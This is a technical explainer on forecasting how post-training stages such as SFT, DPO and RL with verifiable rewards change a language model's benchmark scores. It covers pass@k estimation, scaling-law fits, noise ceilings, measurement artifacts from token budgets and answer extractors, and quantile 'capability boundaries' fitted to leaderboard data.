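# Predicting how post-training changes a language model's capabilities

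## Base models, post-training and the measurements a forecast uses

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers build such a model in two phases. In pre-training, they adjust the network's parameters, its billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given and may respond to a question with more questions. In post-training, developers train the base model further so that it answers questions, follows instructions, declines some requests and works through problems in mathematics or code. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have gone through both phases.

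Developers and outside evaluators often have to make decisions about a model before it is post-trained. They then need to forecast how capable the resulting model will be from the base model and the planned training.

### One model from start to finish

Few developers publish every stage of their work, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the models and their data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). The example here is the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think.

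Olmo 3's pre-training used 5.5 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed with the same next-token objective. The first, called "midtraining", used a 100-billion-token mix rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the second used another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The team included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. The base model had therefore already trained on much of what people associate with post-training, so comparisons between base models should account for what each was trained on.

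The first stage of post-training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions with good answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines SFT as applying the next-token loss to pairs of prompts and responses, so the objective is the same as in pretraining and only the data change. Olmo 3 Think was trained for two passes over about 2.25 million examples. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the responses, with a long passage of reasoning before each final answer.

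Preference optimisation came next. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, developers fit a second network (the reward model) to predict which response people prefer, and then they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the objective, which in slightly simpler notation is:

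maximise the average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response from the model π, R is the reward model's score, and π₀ is a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The KL term grows as π moves away from π₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training too hard against it can raise the score while true quality falls (reward overoptimisation).

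Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. For any response y, let h(y) = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), the amount by which training has raised its log-probability. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻))), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both h values are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the loss falls to about 0.31 with β = 0.1.

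Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think with DPO on 200,000 pairs of responses that no person had judged. They took each preferred response from Qwen3 32B and each rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B, relying on the difference in ability between the two models. They aimed to improve reasoning with this stage, whereas earlier work had mostly used preference data to align models with what people like, so a stage's name does not reliably indicate its purpose.

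The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and a program checks each by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, running code against tests, or confirming that the response obeys the constraints in the instruction. Olmo 3 used a variant of the GRPO algorithm, which credits each response with its reward minus the average reward of its group. If two responses out of eight are right and each right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right responses, credited with +0.75 each, more likely and the wrong ones, credited with −0.25 each, less likely. If all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, so the method requires a model that already succeeds sometimes.

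This stage used about 105,000 prompts. Some were ordinary chat requests whose answers no program can check, and another language model scored those answers from 0 to 1. The team left out the KL penalty, so no term in the objective kept the model close to its starting point. Krishnamurthy treats RLHF, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards as variations on one KL-penalised objective. This helps show how the methods are related, but a forecaster should check whether a given run included the penalty.

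In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) distinguishes the stages by what they teach: SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using scores from a learned judge, and RL with verifiable rewards teaches judgement using scores from a program.

Other developers arrange the stages differently. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes SFT, then RL, then DPO, then a further alignment stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages applied to a base model with 106 billion parameters. The Olmo team also released a variant, RL-Zero, in which RL starts directly from the base model. A procedure's data, algorithm and settings make up its recipe, and a forecast about post-training is incomplete unless it specifies the recipe. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists public checkpoints after each stage for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, which outsiders can use to measure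 what each stage changed.

### Compute and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual approximation is 6ND. Making the prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about 4. For the first pre-training stage of Olmo 3 32B, this gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5.5 × 10¹²), or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

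The rule works less well for RL, where the model learns from responses it has to generate. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 32B run used about five times as much GPU capacity to generate text as to train on it, and their 7B run about fourteen times as much, so counting only training would miss most of the GPU use. Forecasters may also count trial runs differently. For SFT, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and a forecaster may count all four runs or only one. Compute figures are comparable only if they treat generation and trial runs the same way.

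Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Each token contributes minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average of these values. A token given a probability of 0.25 contributes 1.39 with natural logarithms, or 2 bits with base-2 logarithms. Because models split text into tokens differently, researchers comparing them often divide the total in bits by the number of bytes rather than tokens, which gives bits per byte. The Olmo team computed bits per byte on the correct answers to test questions to get a usable signal from models too small to answer any of the questions.

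### Scores: pass@1 and pass@k

Most forecasts in this field are about a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems. The final score is the score after post-training, and the gain is the final score minus the base model's score.

Models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, averaged over the problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

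Nobody knows p exactly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, recommend drawing n samples per problem, with n at least k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Take n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5. There are 252 groups of five, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed rate of 0.2 into the earlier formula, which gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Chen and colleagues prove that their estimator is right on average and show that the shortcut comes out too low.

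The proof requires independent samples from the same model and prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n should be reasonably large relative to k, or the estimate will be unstable. It also warns against using the number of test cases in the formula instead of the number of attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models in opposite orders. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with two sets of solve probabilities for three problems. The first set is 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first set has the higher pass@1, 53% to 13%. But its hardest problem is rarely solved even with many attempts, so the second set has the higher pass@k from k = 11 onwards by direct calculation (the paper's caption puts the crossing at roughly 20). At k = 100, the second set reaches nearly 100% and the first 70%.

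A score also depends on the evaluation settings. The Olmo team fixed the sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is), the maximum length and the method for extracting answers, but repeated runs of the same model still gave different scores. The standard deviation averaged about 1.5 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. An evaluator could check a predicted one-point gain on MMLU with a few runs, but on GPQA a gain of that size would be smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

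### KL divergence and rank correlation

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is the sum over outcomes of P × log(P/Q). If a base model gives two possible answers 50% each, and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence of the trained model from the base model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. In the other direction it is 0.51, so a reported value is ambiguous unless the direction is stated. Real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and there are too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. The result measures how much the model's behaviour has changed, but it doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

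Rank correlation applies when the order of several models matters more than their exact scores. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's predicted rank and its actual rank. Kendall's version is the share of model pairs that the forecast orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Both run from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement).

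A rank correlation from a handful of models is weak evidence, even when it is high. If a forecast orders four checkpoints correctly except that it swaps the top two, Spearman's coefficient is 0.8 and Kendall's is 0.67. A random ordering of four checkpoints has a one in six chance of scoring 0.8 or better on Spearman's measure.

### Scaling laws and the shapes of curves

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to compute, model size or amount of data. Researchers train a series of smaller models, fit the formula's constants to the results, and use it to predict the performance of a larger model that nobody has trained yet. Despite the name, the formula is not guaranteed to hold beyond the range of the results used to fit it.

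Loss usually follows a power law, L(C) = E + a · C^(−α), where C is compute, E is a level that no amount of compute gets below, and a and α are fitted constants. If E is zero, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, and the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Chen and colleagues used this form with model size in place of compute, and wrote the loss of their code models as (N / (5.92 × 10⁷))^(−0.13), where N is the number of parameters. A model with ten times the parameters therefore has about 0.74 times the loss.

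Scores behave differently because they have a top and a bottom. On a four-option test a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and no model passes 100%. The practical top is often lower still, since some of the answer keys are wrong. A saturating sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, respects both limits:

S(C) = F + (T − F) / (1 + (M/C)^b)

F is the floor, T the top, M the compute at which the score is halfway between F and T, and b the steepness. The figures below are invented and use F = 25%, T = 95% and b = 1. The last column shows a power law that passes through the sigmoid's points at 0.1 and 1.

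| Compute as a multiple of M | Loss, power law with α = 0.1 | Score, sigmoid | Score, power law through two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.17 | 26% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 2.52 | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 89% | 115% |
| 100 | 1.26 | 94% | 220% |

The power law agrees perfectly with the two points it was drawn through, and one step further on it predicts an impossible score.

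Early data cannot determine a sigmoid's top, which is often what the forecaster wants to know. When C is far below the midpoint M, the formula is very nearly F + (T − F) · (C/M)^b, so a curve with a high top T and a distant midpoint can look the same as one with a lower top and a nearer midpoint. Sigmoids fitted to RL runs have the same problem.

### Who needs a forecast

A laboratory with several candidate base checkpoints wants to put only the best one through the full post-training recipe, so it only needs to rank them correctly. The Olmo team made a similar choice in midtraining, when it tested candidate data mixes for both the quality of the base model and its "post-trainability", or how well it responds to later training. The team also developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32B model. This assumes that what works at one size works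 at another.

A team budgeting a training run needs to predict how much the run will improve the model. After the first release of Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. At the $2 per GPU-hour they use elsewhere, the extension would cost about $226,000. They stopped for lack of compute while performance was still rising. Whether another three weeks would have been worth the money depends on how much further performance would have risen.

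An evaluator judging whether a model could become dangerous has a harder task, because someone else may do the post-training. The developer may improve its recipe next year, and if the weights are public, anyone with enough GPUs can post-train the model. The evaluator needs to know how high the score could plausibly go under a recipe that may not exist yet, so a forecast of the average result under today's recipe is of limited use.

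## Choosing what to forecast: final score, gain or ranking

Judging a model's safety requires forecasting its final score, budgeting a training run requires forecasting the gain, and picking a base model requires forecasting how the candidates will rank. A developer choosing training problems needs to forecast which individual problems the model will start to solve. A method that predicts one of these well may predict the others poorly, and the final score usually looks much more predictable than the gain.

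### Why final scores look predictable

The final score is the base score plus the gain, so it also reflects differences between the base models. The five models below are invented.

| Model | Base score | Gain | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| W | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| X | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Y | 55 | 14 | 69 |
| Z | 70 | 11 | 81 |

The base score puts the final scores in exactly the right order, a Spearman correlation of 1. Its correlation with the gains is −0.3. Base scores range over 60 points here and gains over only 7, so the base scores decide nearly everything about the final ones. If gains are unrelated to base scores, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between base and final scores is

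σ_b / √(σ_b² + σ_g²)

where σ_b and σ_g are the standard deviations of the base scores and the gains. In the table these are about 21 and 2.4, which gives 0.99. A researcher can push this number towards 1 just by including some very weak and some very strong base models. Adding 12 points to every base score would forecast all five final scores to within 4 points, with no knowledge of which model gains more.

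*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes RL runs started from early pre-training checkpoints. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k after it, and the paper suggests base pass@k as a low-compute indicator of whether RL will produce gains. But this result relates base scores to final scores, not to gains. Among the invented models, those with higher base scores always have higher final scores, yet base scores don't predict gains.

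A ranking is easy to forecast when the models' base scores differ by more than their gains do. Models V to Z keep their order because their base scores are 15 points apart and no two gains differ by more than 7. When base scores are close, ranking the models requires forecasting their gains. For example, if three candidates start at 40, 42 and 44 and gain 15, 14 and 8, they finish at 55, 56 and 52, so the best base model ends up last.

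*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) includes a small test of predicting rankings. After 200 steps of RL on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, Qwen2.5-14B scored highest, followed by Qwen3-4B and then Qwen2.5-7B. This order broadly matched their scores on a test of the base models. It is encouraging that the test correctly suggested the smaller Qwen3-4B would beat Qwen2.5-7B, but a random ordering of three models has a one in six chance of being exactly right.

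### Which problems improve

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) measured how predictable gains on individual problems were across eighteen post-training runs on two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Ten of the runs are public RL checkpoints that start from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model specialised in mathematics. The other eight start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on long reasoning traces and so is a "base" only in that these runs started from it. Six of the eight are public RL checkpoints. Duan trained the other two by on-policy distillation, in which a model writes responses and is trained to match another model's token probabilities on them.

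The problems come from mathematics competitions. Duan removed any that matched a problem in six public RL training sets, which left 1,264. Adding 268 from competitions held in 2025 and 2026 brought the total to 1,532. The starting models answered most problems 256 times each, and the trained models 64 times. The main analysis uses problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. There were 156 of these for the distilled model and 249 for the mathematics model.

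If a signal correlates weakly with the gains, the signal may be poor, or the gains may be mostly random, in which case no signal could do better. To tell these apart, Duan computes a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any signal available before training could be expected to reach. The calculation splits the runs into two halves and averages each problem's gain within each half. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of averages, itself averaged over all possible splits, is r. If the halves agree closely, the average over all the runs must be reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives that reliability:

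R = 2r / (1 + r)

The ceiling is √R. For example, if r is 0.7, R is 0.82 and the ceiling is 0.91. The ceiling is below 1 because the average gain still contains some noise from each run, which even a perfect measure of what the runs have in common can't predict. A signal whose correlation with the average gain is ρ captures ρ²/R of the explainable variance.

The ceiling calculated using only runs from unrelated families was 0.89 for the distilled model and 0.90 for the mathematics model. For each model, groups working separately with different algorithms had largely improved performance on the same problems, but these problems differed between the two models. On 152 problems that both models solved at least occasionally and at most half the time, their average gains correlated at only 0.25. Duan also had a language model label each problem by topic, answer type, number of steps and similar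 features, but the labels captured just 0.02 of the explainable variance. How much training improves performance on a problem seems to depend on how the particular model handles it.

Signals measured before training did much worse than the ceiling. The table gives their correlations with the average gain on the problems that a larger model could solve (127 and 191), because some of the likelihood measures need a correct solution to score.

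| | Distilled model | Mathematics model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average log-probability of a correct solution's tokens | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Lowest log-probability of any token in a correct solution | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Pass rate of a larger model in the same family | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All signals combined by ridge regression | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on these problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |
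| Share of explainable variance captured: gain | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Share of explainable variance captured: final accuracy | 0.54 | 0.58 |

For the distilled model, the best signal explains 0.52²/0.95², or 0.30, of the explainable variance in gains. The same set of signals explains about twice as much of the variance in final accuracy. This is the same effect as in the invented table, but across real problems instead of models. The effect is even clearer when Duan includes problems that the distilled model already solved more than half the time. On those, the starting pass rate correlates at 0.90 with final accuracy and −0.79 with the gain, since a problem solved 95% of the time can improve by only 5 points.

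A model's pass rate on a problem before RL can be a poor guide to its pass rate afterwards. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, sampled a distilled model 128 times per problem on AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition. The model solved two of the problems 14 times each. After RL with a recipe called ProRL, it solved the first 105 times out of 128 and the second not at all. The two halves of the 128 attempts on the first problem had 53 and 52 successes, and the second problem had none in either half, so sampling luck does not explain the difference.

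The best predictor Duan found for a new run's gains was the gains of another run. The gains of one existing checkpoint from a different family correlated with the new run's gains at 0.52 for the distilled model and 0.34 for the mathematics model. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.17 for the best signal from the starting model, and 0.33 and 0.17 for all the signals combined. The checkpoint predicted gains better than the best starting-model signal on 17 of the 18 runs. For the distilled model, averaging more checkpoints raised the correlation to 0.62 with two and 0.67 with seven.

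Part of this advantage comes from subtracting the same starting score from every run. If the starting model happens to do badly on a problem when sampled, every run's gain on that problem looks too large, and the runs appear to agree more than they do. Duan repeated the comparison with separate samples from the starting model for the checkpoint and the new run. The checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than the 0.28 and 0.16 for the best starting-model signal.

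The high ceilings also apply to the average of several runs, while most forecasters have to predict a single run. About two thirds of the variation in a single run's gains was specific to that run on the distilled model, and more than half was on the mathematics model. A base model that nobody has post-trained yet also has no earlier checkpoint to use. Duan's evidence comes from small models and competition mathematics, so it is not known whether the same holds for much larger models or other kinds of task.

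### When the starting model runs out of tokens

Any error in the starting score carries over to the gain. If an evaluation understates the starting model's score by 10 points, it overstates the gain by 10 points, unless it also understates the trained model's score.

A common cause is the token budget, the maximum length of each response. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, and RL often changes how long responses are. Chen Yang measured this on 1,000 problems, comparing the distilled model with DeepScaleR, an RL model trained from it. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the distilled model's responses hit the limit, against 12.2% of DeepScaleR's. With 32,000 tokens, the figures were 5.6% and about 0.4%. The gain measured at 8,000 tokens therefore includes many problems on which the distilled model just needed more tokens.

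Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, worked out how much of the gain this explains for 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All of them started from models that already wrote long reasoning before answering. Each model answered every problem eight times, and the score at a given budget is

pass@1 = f × a

where f is the share of responses that finish within the budget and a is the share of finished responses that are right. The change in the score then splits into two parts:

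- finishing: (f_RL − f_start) × a_RL
- reliability: f_start × (a_RL − a_start)

Suppose the starting model finishes 50% of its responses and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 30%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 65% of those right, for a score of 58.5%. The gain is 28.5 points. Finishing more responses accounts for 0.4 × 0.65, or 26 points, and greater reliability on finished responses accounts for 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 points. The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. Using the starting model's 60% accuracy for the first part and the 90% finishing rate after RL for the second would give 24 and 4.5 points.

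Yang takes out a third part, reach, before computing the other two. To calculate reach, Yang takes the RL model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, then subtracts the starting model's score on problems where the RL model finished and failed all eight. Yang averages both scores over the whole test set. The subtraction matters because either model can fail all eight attempts at a problem it occasionally solves.

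At budgets of 4k and 8k tokens, changes in how often the models finished made up 82% of the combined size of the finishing and reliability changes. Yang used half of each model's attempts to select problems on which the RL model finished more often and scored higher at 4k, then scored the models on the other half of the attempts. The RL models averaged 0.68 and the starting models 0.44. With 64k tokens, the starting models scored 0.80, so they could usually solve these problems when given more tokens.

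Every recipe also has a training cap, the longest response allowed during RL. The table shows the split for five recipes on 300 physics problems, with the budget set at or next to each recipe's cap. The last four columns are in percentage points.

| Recipe | Budget | Share finished, before → after | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8k | 45% → 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
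| JustRL-DeepSeek | 16k | 82% → 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
| DeepMath | 24k | 94% → 99% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
| QuestA | 24k | 98% → 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24k | 98% → 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |

ProRL v2 has by far the largest gain, and all of it comes from finishing more responses. Its negative reliability figure is misleading, because the problems it newly finishes are harder than the rest and lower its average. On problems that both models finish, its reliability rises by 2.3 points. In the sixteen recipes whose starting models already finished at least 93% of their responses within the cap, reliability rose every time, by 3.2 points on average, and the share of finished responses barely changed.

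The budget can also hide a gain. QuestA learned to write longer responses under a 24k training cap, and when limited to 16k it scores below its starting model on physics. Yang recommends comparing a recipe with its starting model at a budget no smaller than the training cap, and reporting both the score and the share of responses that finish.

Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics test sets. However, a problem can't count towards reach if the starting model left even one of its eight attempts unfinished. Including problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes left unfinished would raise ProRL v2's reach on physics to about 6.7 points. The split helps a forecaster more in finding what a gain consists of than in settling whether RL adds new abilities, a dispute covered later with the evidence on larger models. Grading also affects the split,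 since in a sample of 40 problems where reliability had improved, 12 of the RL model's wins were due to the form of the answer or how the checker graded it.

### When the scorer misses the answer

A starting model can also finish its response, give the right answer and still get no credit. Most evaluations use a program called an answer extractor to find the answer in a response, and many extractors look only inside a box written in mathematical markup. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended one response with a plain sentence giving B as its answer. After RL on mathematics, the model put the B in a box. An extractor that read only boxes marked the first response wrong and the second right. Over 500 questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with this extractor and 9.8 points when an extractor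 that accepted either form was used on the same responses.

Lyu compared four pairs of 7B models in this way on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code and 4.0 points with the extractor that accepted both forms. When all the comparisons were pooled, a change of format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses in place of the second extractor. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt did not remove the problem, because the RL models followed that instruction more often than the base models did.

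The share of a gain that comes from format depends on the model, prompt and extractor together, so a forecaster has to check it each time instead of discounting published gains by these percentages. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the extractors to tests that the extractors' developers do not use them for. On a 32B pair trained with a different recipe, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, with wide uncertainty. The base model in that pair already boxed its answers when asked.

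Duan had the same issue with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which often failed to give a final boxed answer. The main analysis therefore excludes problems where more than a quarter of the starting model's responses lacked one. Including those problems raises the component shared across runs from 36% to 87% of the variation in a single run's gains. The fraction of responses without a final answer correlates only weakly with a problem's gain (0.26), but Duan attributes that part of the gain to answer formatting rather than to the problem itself.

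Refusals and blank answers have a similar effect. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with an RL-trained reasoning model of the same size on factual questions. The Instruct model left 2,492 questions without a usable answer and the RL model left 63, but on the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.1%). Tu and colleagues also criticise papers that allow the RL model many attempts per problem and the base model only one or a few. They found that several well-known gains shrank or disappeared once the number of attempts, the prompts and the dataset versions matched.

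Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for language models and found that most reported starting scores well below the official ones for the same models. Prompt templates are another source of error, particularly for Qwen models.

### Fixing the target and baseline

A forecaster can settle these choices before fitting any formula:

1. Write down the target and the decision it will inform. If the decision is a ranking and the candidates' base scores are close, forecast their gains.
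2. Choose the token budget to suit that decision. For a product with an 8k limit, test both models at 8k, where finishing on time is a real improvement. To find out what a model can do when length is no obstacle, use a budget at or above the training cap at which the starting model nearly always finishes.
3. Use the same number of attempts, answer extractor and dataset version for both models, with a prompt that gives the starting model a fair chance to answer in the expected form. Test the starting model first and read some of the responses that the extractor could not score. Keep all the responses so that a second extractor can score them later.
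4. Sample the starting model twice, using one set to compute the predictors and the other to compute the gain. Otherwise an unlucky set of samples lowers the predictor and raises the gain at once, which creates a false negative correlation.
5. Choose a simple forecast for the new method to beat. For final scores, this can be the base score plus the average gain from earlier runs. For individual problems, it can be the gains of an existing checkpoint trained from the same model.
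6. If several runs from the same starting model are available, compute the noise ceiling. A correlation of 0.5 leaves a lot of room for improvement under a ceiling of 0.9 and almost none under a ceiling of 0.55.

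## Forecasting from pre-training compute with data on public models

Thousands of post-trained models already have public scores, so a forecaster can make a first estimate without training anything. The forecaster takes the pre-training compute of the planned base model, finds models that other people built from bases with about that much compute, and sees how well they scored. The estimate depends heavily on which models are in the data and how the tests work.

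### What the leaderboards record

Most of the data comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. People submitted models, and Hugging Face tested them all on the same questions with the same settings. The first version ran from 2023 to June 2024, and the results table in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* has about 7,260 rows. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that by the end, models had matched human scores on several of the tests, and some had probably trained on the test questions or close copies. Some questions and scoring rules also contained errors. Version 2 replaced all the tests and ran until March 2025.

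The table describes the six tests in version 2. The guessing rates follow from the number of answer options, which Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* lists for most of the tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Answer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions about format | Written | About 0% |
| BBH | 23 tasks in arithmetic, logic and language | Multiple choice | Varies by task |
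| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set from school competitions | Written | About 0% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Four options | 25% |
| MuSR | Long puzzles, such as murder mysteries | Two, three or five options | About 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | Ten options | 10% |

On the multiple-choice tests, the evaluation software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model writes no reasoning before it answers, which limits what we can infer from these scores about models trained to reason at length.

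Hugging Face's published version 2 results have 4,576 rows. Each row gives a model's name, base model, number of parameters, upload date and scores, but not its pre-training tokens, training compute or post-training details. Researchers therefore estimate pre-training compute by looking up each base model's token count and applying the 6ND rule. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Every model derived from the same base gets the same figure, however much post-training it had.

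Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, added a newer set called Proteus-2k. They ran the leaderboard's tests on open models released between April 2024 and March 2026. They chose mainly the models with the most likes on Hugging Face and added some recent laboratory releases by hand. The paper gives the set's size as 2,400 models in one place and 1,346 in another. The version on Hugging Face has about 2,450 rows.

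### Fitting a capability boundary

Zhang and colleagues estimate a "capability boundary" for post-trained models at each level of pre-training compute. The boundary is the 0.98 quantile of scores, meaning that 98% of post-trained models with that much pre-training compute score at or below it.

They avoid the maximum because a single odd model can determine it. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next best scores from the same base model were 36% and 8%. The maximum also tends to rise as more people try, even if methods don't improve.

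To fit a quantile, they use the pinball loss. For a model with score y, let r = y − q, where q is the height of the curve at that model's compute. The loss is

0.98 · r if the model is above the curve, and 0.02 · |r| if it is below

A model 10 points above the curve adds 0.098 to the total loss, and a model 10 points below adds only 0.002. Suppose 100 models have the same compute, with two above the curve and 98 below. Raising the curve by a small ε reduces the loss from the first group by 2 × 0.98ε and increases the loss from the second by 98 × 0.02ε. Both equal 1.96ε, so moving the curve would not reduce the total loss. If three models were above the curve and 97 below, raising it would reduce the loss. In practice, Zhang and colleagues use a slightly smoothed version, (1/κ) · log(1 + e^(κr)) − 0.02 · r with κ = 50, which has no sharp corner at r = 0.

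The curve itself is a sigmoid in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

This is the same saturating sigmoid as before, with its floor at y₀ and its top at y₀ + L. The fit keeps the top at or below 100% and requires β to be at least zero, so the curve cannot fall as compute rises.

The next table gives the fitted boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the compute of Olmo 3 32B's first pre-training stage. The other columns summarise how much post-training raised the base models' scores and whether later leaderboard models stayed within the boundary.

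| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Gain from post-training | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% | Large | Rose, mostly early on |
| BBH | 70.0% | Small | Steady |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | Large | Rose |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Small | Steady |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Small | Steady |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Small | Steady |

These are raw scores, so the boundary on GPQA is only about 17 points above guessing. On MMLU-Pro, base models already lie close to the boundary, so post-training should improve scores little under this test's conditions.

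The reanalysis *Executive summary* rebuilt the method from the paper's equations and matched all six figures to within 0.05 points. It used only the 3,663 leaderboard models with enough information to estimate compute. Their base models were pre-trained with about 2.6 × 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so 10²⁴ is near the top of the data. Raising the smoothing constant κ from 50 to 200 moved at least one of the six figures by 3.3 points, so the decimal places in the table suggest more precision than the method has.

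### Testing the boundary on later models

To test whether the curve holds for models released later, Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, then each of the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the curve on each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. They measured the pinball loss on the new models and the calibration error, which is the gap between the intended 98% and the share of new models at or below the curve, measured within ranges of compute. If only 95.8% of new models are at or below the curve, the error is 2.2 points.

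The table gives averages over the three tests and six benchmarks. The first row is a baseline that doesn't use compute and predicts the same boundary for every model.

| Curve | Calibration error on later models | Pinball loss on later models |
|---|---|---|
| One constant | 3.60% | 0.00623 |
| One constant for each range of compute | 2.81% | 0.00500 |
| Flexible rising curve (I-spline) | 2.41% | 0.00492 |
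| Sigmoid | 2.21% | 0.00493 |

The paper's main evidence that compute helps is the drop in calibration error from 3.6% to 2.2%. This error measures how closely the share of models scoring at or below the forecast boundary matches the intended share, not how close forecast scores are to the true ones. A useless forecast can therefore do well on it. If the boundary were 100% for every model, all of them would score at or below it, and the calibration error would be 2.0%, which is better than the sigmoid's.

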